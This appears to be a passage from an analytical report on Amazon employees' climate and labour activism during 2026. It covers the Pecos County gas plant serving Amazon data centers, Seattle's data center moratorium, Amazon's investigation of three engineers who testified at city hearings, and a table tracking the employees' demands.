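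Nobody outside Amazon can work out what percentage of its power is carbon-free each hour, because the company declined to tell McDonnell what mix of sources powers its data centers. The matching isn't fully local, since Amazon has buildings in 66 countries and carbon-free energy projects in 30. Amazon promises to report in future what percentage of its power is carbon-free. That could be a big improvement if the company calculates the figure for each hour and each grid.

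The signers' demand for renewable power would exclude even a new reactor running day and night next to a data center, because nuclear power is carbon-free but not renewable. It is unclear whether they intended this. Steady supply is the hardest part of their demand to meet with wind and solar power, so asking for "carbon-free" power would be easier to defend and harder for Amazon to dismiss.

### The gas plant in Pecos County

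The signers predicted that Amazon's data centers would force utilities to build gas plants. In August 2026 Amazon confirmed a data center campus with an on-site gas plant in Pecos County, West Texas. Thomas (2026), in *Scoop*, had connected Amazon's construction filings to a site called GW Ranch, where the plant would have 35 turbines and up to 7.65 GW of capacity. Thomas wrote that Amazon had run all its data centers on grid power until 2026.

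Amazon owns the land and the data centers, but another company is developing the plant. Amazon told Thomas that it had acquired the site and planned to buy the plant's power. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation lists an Amazon subsidiary as the owner of a $300 million data center building there. Pacifico GW LLC applied for the plant's air permit, according to the *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application* from TCEQ, the state's environmental regulator. Baxtel's trade directory entry, *Amazon*, says Pacifico Energy is still developing the plant and will sell its output to Amazon. Ownership makes little practical difference because the plant won't be able to sell power to the grid and will run for the data centers on the site.

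The plant's permit sets a ceiling of about 33 million US tons of greenhouse gases a year (about 30 million metric tons). The application proposed 33.2 million tons, and Inside Climate News' *Developer calls GW Ranch in Pecos County, Texas, the largest power project* describes the permitted amount as "up to 33 million tons". The Financial Times report says the plant is expected to emit about that much CO2, but CTV News' *Amazon behind massive private gas plant for new data centres* notes that facilities rarely reach their ceilings.

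Emissions below the permit's ceiling could still be very large. Thomas points out that the permit also describes a delivered output of 5 GW. If the ceiling assumes that all 35 turbines run at full capacity, and emissions fall in proportion to output, producing 5 GW would emit about 20 million metric tons a year, equal to a quarter of Amazon's 2025 footprint. Webb (2026), in *Amazon to run West Texas data center on massive gas plant*, reports that the dirtiest power plant in the country in 2024, a coal plant in Alabama, emitted just over 20 million tons.

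Most of this is still years away. Pacifico Energy promised first power in the first half of 2027. *Stop Amazon's Texas Gas Plant*, a campaign page by Prime Members for Cleaner Amazon, forecasts about 1 GW in 2027 and 5 GW or more by 2031. By the same rough scaling, the first gigawatt would emit about 4 million tons a year, slightly more than Amazon's market-based emissions figure for all the electricity it bought in 2025.

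In its statement on the campus, Amazon refers to "new on-site generation" and never mentions gas. It says the generation won't raise electricity costs for Texas families, that the campus will use water unfit for drinking or irrigation, and that the site is designed to move to grid power when a connection is available. Amazon doesn't control when that will be. Just before it confirmed the project, Governor Greg Abbott announced what Webb calls a de facto moratorium on data center approvals while regulators audit proposals. Luke Metzger of Environment Texas, an advocacy group, told Webb that the danger of on-site plants is that companies burn gas instead of using a grid with growing amounts of wind, solar and batteries.

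Amazon is "exploring" solar power and batteries at the site. Pacifico's plan includes 750 MW of solar, which at midday would cover about 15% of a 5 GW load. Amazon also points to 10 GW of carbon-free projects it has enabled elsewhere in Texas. Even at an average of a third of their capacity, a fairly generous assumption for wind and solar, those projects would produce less electricity than 5 GW of gas running around the clock. Amazon could still report 100% renewable energy under annual matching if it bought enough wind and solar power elsewhere.

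Pecos may not be the only such plant. According to Thomas, Amazon confirmed in August that it was in talks with the developers of a 4.5 GW gas plant in Homer City, Pennsylvania. Prime Members for a Cleaner Amazon claims on its petition page that eight gas plants are under construction to serve Amazon's data centers, but the page alone is not enough to establish that count.

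## What happened after the letter?

Amazon doesn't seem to have negotiated with the signers, and AECJ soon took its complaints outside the company. Over the next year its members rallied against Amazon's immigration contracts, asked Seattle to regulate data centers, and filed a civil rights complaint against their employer. Amazon made some concessions over the same period, but none met any of the letter's three demands, and there is little evidence that the letter caused them.

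### Winter and spring

When Amazon announced its second large round of layoffs in January 2026, AECJ said in a statement that "Earth's Best Employer", a phrase from Amazon's leadership principles, was becoming "a career dead-end". In *Amazon's AI push raises employee climate, layoff concerns*, Halverson also reported that employees found the company's AI tools useful for repetitive work, but that pressure to use them all day for mundane tasks was wearing down people who worried about energy use. That fits the letter's complaint about waste, though Halverson gives no numbers.

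On 13 February, AECJ and nine other activist groups rallied outside Amazon's Seattle headquarters. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, put the crowd at 200 to 250. The protesters wanted AWS to stop hosting Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP), and Amazon to end its partnership with Palantir. They had also planned to demand that Ring drop Flock Safety, which sells surveillance technology to police, but Ring had announced the day before that it was doing so.

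Eliza Pan, a co-founder of AECJ, told the crowd that Ring's decision was "a big victory for every single person here". Ring said in a statement, printed in NationofChange's *Seattle protesters confront Amazon over ICE contracts and surveillance ties* (2026), that the integration would have taken "significantly more time and resources than anticipated" and had never launched. That explanation was convenient for Ring, which had just run a Super Bowl advertisement for a feature that searches a neighborhood's cameras for lost dogs. Many viewers had found it sinister, and the backlash probably contributed to the decision. The letter is a much less likely cause, since it came out eleven weeks earlier and does not mention Flock.

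By April, Amazon Employees for Climate Justice (AECJ) also had a joint petition with Amazon Teamsters, which organizes warehouse workers and drivers. The petition, *Amazon leadership*, says AWS recently earned $64 million from contracts with ICE and CBP, and asks Amazon to drop them. It also asks Amazon to keep immigration agents out of its buildings unless they have a judicial warrant, to stop any warehouse from becoming a detention center, and to support workers whose immigration status changes. These demands are better than those in the letter's section on surveillance, because Amazon could say yes or no to each one and outsiders could mostly tell whether it had complied.

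### Seattle pauses large data centers

In April 2026, Seattle learned that four companies had approached its public electricity utility, Seattle City Light, about building five large data centers. Their combined maximum demand would be 369 MW, enough for about 300,000 homes, according to Seattle City Council's *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework* (2026). CoStar reported that Amazon was not one of the four, and Amazon told Fortune it had no plans to build data centers within the city limits. Mayor Katie Wilson raised the possibility of a moratorium that month.

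Three Amazon software engineers who belonged to AECJ, Patrick Schloesser, Liesl Wigand and Darius Irani, spoke under their own names at two council committee hearings on 3 June. In the letter, the group had asked Amazon to run its data centers on new renewable power, and its members were now asking the city to set the rules. Irani suggested that Seattle could require renewable energy and better cooling. Wigand wanted local governments and their communities to decide the terms of construction together. Schloesser asked for city jobs to be funded by a tax on companies that carry out large layoffs, and for an end to the non-disclosure agreements and shell companies that hide who is behind a project, according to Rogelberg and Quartz (2026).

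The full council adopted the moratorium unanimously on 9 June. More than 50 people testified that day, including other AECJ members, and nobody spoke in favor of data centers, GeekWire reported. Councilmembers said they had received more than 98,000 emails. The moratorium would very likely have passed without the Amazon engineers, given that much pressure and a mayor who had raised the idea two months earlier, but they made it harder to present the measure as a fight between the technology industry and everyone else.

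The ordinance stops the city from accepting or approving applications for data centers above 20 megavolt-amperes, or roughly 20 MW. It took effect when Wilson signed it on 11 June and lasts 365 days, after which the council can renew it for six months at a time. The City of Seattle's *An ordinance relating to land use and zoning* (2026) also lets any facility already operating expand by up to 20 megavolt-amperes. This exemption is wider than it first appears because Seattle has roughly 30 small data centers.

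30 facilities × 20 megavolt-amperes = 600 megavolt-amperes

In theory, the exemption therefore permits more new demand than the five proposals would have created, but actual use is unlikely to come close to that. The five projects would have drawn ten times as much power as all the city's existing data centers, so the existing ones average little more than 1 MW each.

City departments must propose permanent rules during the pause. Their work plan includes zoning standards, which the council expects to consider by March 2027, and a "community benefits framework" covering labor standards and verified reports of energy use. Parts of the framework may be voluntary. The plan does not include a renewable energy requirement or Schloesser's layoff tax. Departments are to consult labor unions, environmental groups and the affected industry, among others, but the plan does not specifically mention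 tech workers, who had asked to take part.

The Seattle Times op-ed *Seattle's data center moratorium* (2026) called the measure "symbolic politics". That is about right for Amazon, whose data centers in the region are clustered in Oregon, according to GeekWire. But the measure was more than symbolic for City Light, because the five projects together could have drawn about a third as much power as the whole city uses on an average day.

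### The investigation and the complaint

In Amazon's first public response to the testimony, spokesperson Margaret Callahan told Fortune that the company respected "our colleagues' right to voice their opinions". But on 9 June, Irani received an invitation to discuss a "confidential" matter, and the next day Amazon's Employee Relations staff questioned the three separately over Zoom. Schloesser got an unexpected call less than half an hour before he was due to present months of work to dozens of colleagues. *Amazon employees say they’re facing termination for backing data center limits* (Field, 2026) reports that Irani said the interviewer also asked about other Amazon employees who had attended the hearings.

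On 18 June, AECJ filed a complaint for the three with the Seattle Office for Civil Rights. Seattle, unusually, bars private employers from discriminating over political ideology. The *Resolution in Support of Workers’ Political Speech about AI without Retaliation* (2026) dates that protection to 1973. MLK Labor, the area's labor council, passed the resolution on the day of the filing and promised to urge the city to defend the workers. The office must decide whether there is reasonable cause to believe the allegations. If the complaint succeeds, remedies can include back pay, damages and reinstatement.

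The main factual dispute is whether the engineers were speaking for Amazon or for themselves. Amazon says the three may have testified "in their capacity as Amazonians" rather than as individuals, and that it applies its policy on company representatives to everyone. The complaint says they testified on their own time, used public information and "made no mention of their employer", according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Workers Say Data Center Testimony Prompted HR Calls* (2026).

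That last claim is hard to reconcile with Schloesser's reported testimony. Rogelberg quotes Schloesser as naming Amazon when giving its capital spending, then saying that "the leaders at my company" had laid off 30,000 corporate employees. Anyone following the news would know which company that was. The engineers also introduced themselves as members of a group with "Amazon" in its name. Seattle Channel's *2026/2027 Land Use and Sustainability Committee* (2026) lists a captioned recording of one of the 3 June hearings, so the civil rights office can check much of the wording.

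Still, mentioning an employer is different from speaking for it. According to Field, the speakers gave their roles and their AECJ membership, and did not use phrases like "software engineer at Amazon". Halverson reported in *Amazon employees say they were interrogated over data center comments* that each opened by expressing pride in living in a city where workers are "legally protected against retaliation by their employers". A company spokesperson would be unlikely to open that way. Schloesser's remark was also about layoffs, and Callahan said employees are "always free to talk about their working environment".

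Amazon's fuller statement to Bloomberg, which Claims Journal carried, is more worrying than its policy. Callahan said the company had considered both how the employees represented themselves and "how their comments were received by others". Journalists naturally wrote headlines about Amazon engineers. If Amazon counts that coverage against employees who testify, they can avoid trouble only by testifying on subjects the press won't report.

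The two sides disagree less about the threat of dismissal than the headlines suggest. Field wrote that Employee Relations staff told all three they could face discipline up to and including termination. In Claims Journal's narrower account of the complaint, Amazon told each of them that the investigation could lead to discipline, and told one that this could include termination. Amazon denies having plans to fire them or telling them they were at risk. But it also told GeekWire that termination came up in answer to a direct question, so it concedes that someone from the company discussed it. An employee who asks whether an investigation could lead to dismissal, and doesn't hear a plain "no", has good reason to be frightened. AECJ members also had reason to worry because Amazon had fired two of the group's leaders in 2020.

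Dave reports in *3 Amazon Workers Say They're Under Investigation for Speaking Out* that two other Amazon workers spoke at later council meetings and had received no notice of an investigation when the complaint was filed. This helps Amazon's case a little because it suggests that supporting regulation was not enough to trigger an investigation. But the last of those meetings was little more than a week before the filing, and Amazon may not have wanted more cases after the first three caused trouble. A better test would be whether Amazon has ever investigated an employee who, without permission, praised its projects at a public hearing.

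Based on the reported facts, the engineers have the stronger argument about whom they represented. Their legal position is less certain, because the civil rights office would have to connect the investigation to the engineers' political beliefs, and it might decide that questioning people without punishing them is not discrimination.

Amazon told the three that its investigation might take one to two weeks. As of 5 December 2026, neither Amazon nor the city appears to have announced an outcome. The Financial Times described Irani as an Amazon software engineer in late November, so Irani, at least, seems to have kept the job.

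### AECJ a year on

Faisal (2026) reports in *More Than 1,000 Amazon Workers Are Campaigning* that the Financial Times interviewed a dozen current and former employees for its report of 22 November 2026. In Al Bayan's Arabic version of that report, روزنر-أودين puts AECJ's membership at more than 1,000 and says it has grown in recent months as office workers came to see Amazon's part in the AI race as a risk to their jobs. Members had recently handed out leaflets in Seattle, where Amazon has about 50,000 corporate staff, and planned further action in the coming months.

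The membership figure is hard to interpret. In June, Dave had described AECJ as a collective of "thousands" of current and former workers, but that count may include more people who have left. It is also unclear what makes someone a member. Faisal makes the stronger claim that 1,000 employees are "campaigning" to slow construction, though only a handful have testified in public.

Employees told the Financial Times that there was little room for dissent inside Amazon. A senior employee said that questioning the company's direction had become taboo, and another said they felt they were training the technology that would take over their work. These accounts come from a dozen people willing to talk to a newspaper, so they don't show how common such feelings are among 350,000 corporate employees. The June investigation makes the fear of speaking out easier to believe, even though the three engineers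 said colleagues had sent them many messages of support and no criticism.

AECJ also hopes to benefit from November's midterm elections, because several Democrats had promised closer oversight of data center construction. Pan, a former Amazon program manager, argued that anyone who wants to rein in OpenAI and Anthropic should include Amazon. This strategy is sensible for a small group, because a thousand members have very little power over a company with 1.5 million employees, but a few engineers who know the industry can be useful allies in a local hearing.

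### Promises to host communities, and votes in Ohio

In October 2026, AWS chief Matt Garman announced that the company would invest more than $1 billion over five years in the communities where it builds data centers. AWS also promised to stop using non-disclosure agreements with local officials and to invest in electricity grids and water systems.

Spread evenly over five years, the $1 billion pledge is $200 million a year. That is about 0.09% of the $220 billion Amazon expects to spend on capital projects in 2026, or roughly eight hours of spending. Amazon can easily afford it. A small town could still do a lot with its share, but the money does nothing to reduce emissions.

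Ending the non-disclosure agreements may matter more, because residents can't object to a project before they know about it. It is also the Amazon action that most closely matches a request from an AECJ member. Schloesser asked for it in June, and Amazon promised it four months later. But the request does not appear in the letter, and Amazon was facing opposition to data centers in many places. A Gallup poll that Rogelberg cites found that 70% of Americans opposed building one in their area. As reported, the promise covers agreements with officials but not the shell companies Schloesser mentioned.

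Ohio is one of the places where that opposition reached the ballot. Faisal reports that voters there approved 21 local measures in November to limit the size and electricity use of new data centers. The measures affect three Amazon projects with 1.8 GW of capacity and about $17 billion of planned investment. That would be almost three-quarters of the $23 billion Amazon plans to invest in the state by 2030.

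These numbers need confirmation from Ohio election records or from Amazon. Faisal's article, published on the technology news site Paktechstan, wrongly lists greater transparency about new projects among the letter's demands. "Affected" could mean anything from a smaller building to a cancelled one. If the figures are right, the Ohio votes threaten far more Amazon construction than Seattle's moratorium does. Nothing in the report connects the votes to AECJ. Make Amazon Pay, an international campaign, says Amazon has withdrawn some US data center plans because of community resistance, but it doesn't name the plans.

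### The three demands in December 2026

| What the signers demanded | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A public plan for additional, local renewable power, 24/7 | No such plan; Amazon still relies on annual matching and intends to buy power from the Pecos County gas plant |
| An end to custom AI that helps companies drill for oil and gas | No announced change |
| A detailed path to its climate commitments | The 2040 pledge stands, without an interim target for total emissions |
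| Working groups of non-managers with a say over AI and layoffs | No sign of any |
| No help with surveillance of civilians in Gaza | No announced change |
| No collaboration with companies that specialize in drone warfare | No announced change |
| No support for mass deportation | No announced end to AWS's work for ICE and CBP |

Amazon could have let a contract lapse or dropped an oil project without telling anyone, so the lack of an announced change doesn't prove that nothing changed. On energy, though, the company has moved further from what the signers wanted with the Pecos County plant.

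The demand for an employee voice has been no more successful. More rounds of layoffs went ahead, and Amazon has not announced any way for ordinary employees to influence them. Garman's pledge offers something to towns but not to staff. Amazon's clearest response to employees who wanted a say over AI was the June investigation.

Ring's break with Flock is the nearest thing to progress on surveillance, but the cancelled integration had never launched. Amazon doesn't seem to have announced that it has withdrawn the police-request tool that employees criticized in the letter.

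In November 2026, Make Amazon Pay was still accusing AWS of supplying cloud services to ICE. AECJ and the Teamsters put the ICE and CBP contracts at $64 million, a trivial amount for Amazon, so revenue alone is unlikely to be why Amazon keeps them. A more likely reason is that refusing to serve two agencies at the center of the administration's agenda would put the rest of its federal business at considerable risk, including its plan to invest up to $50 billion in government computing.
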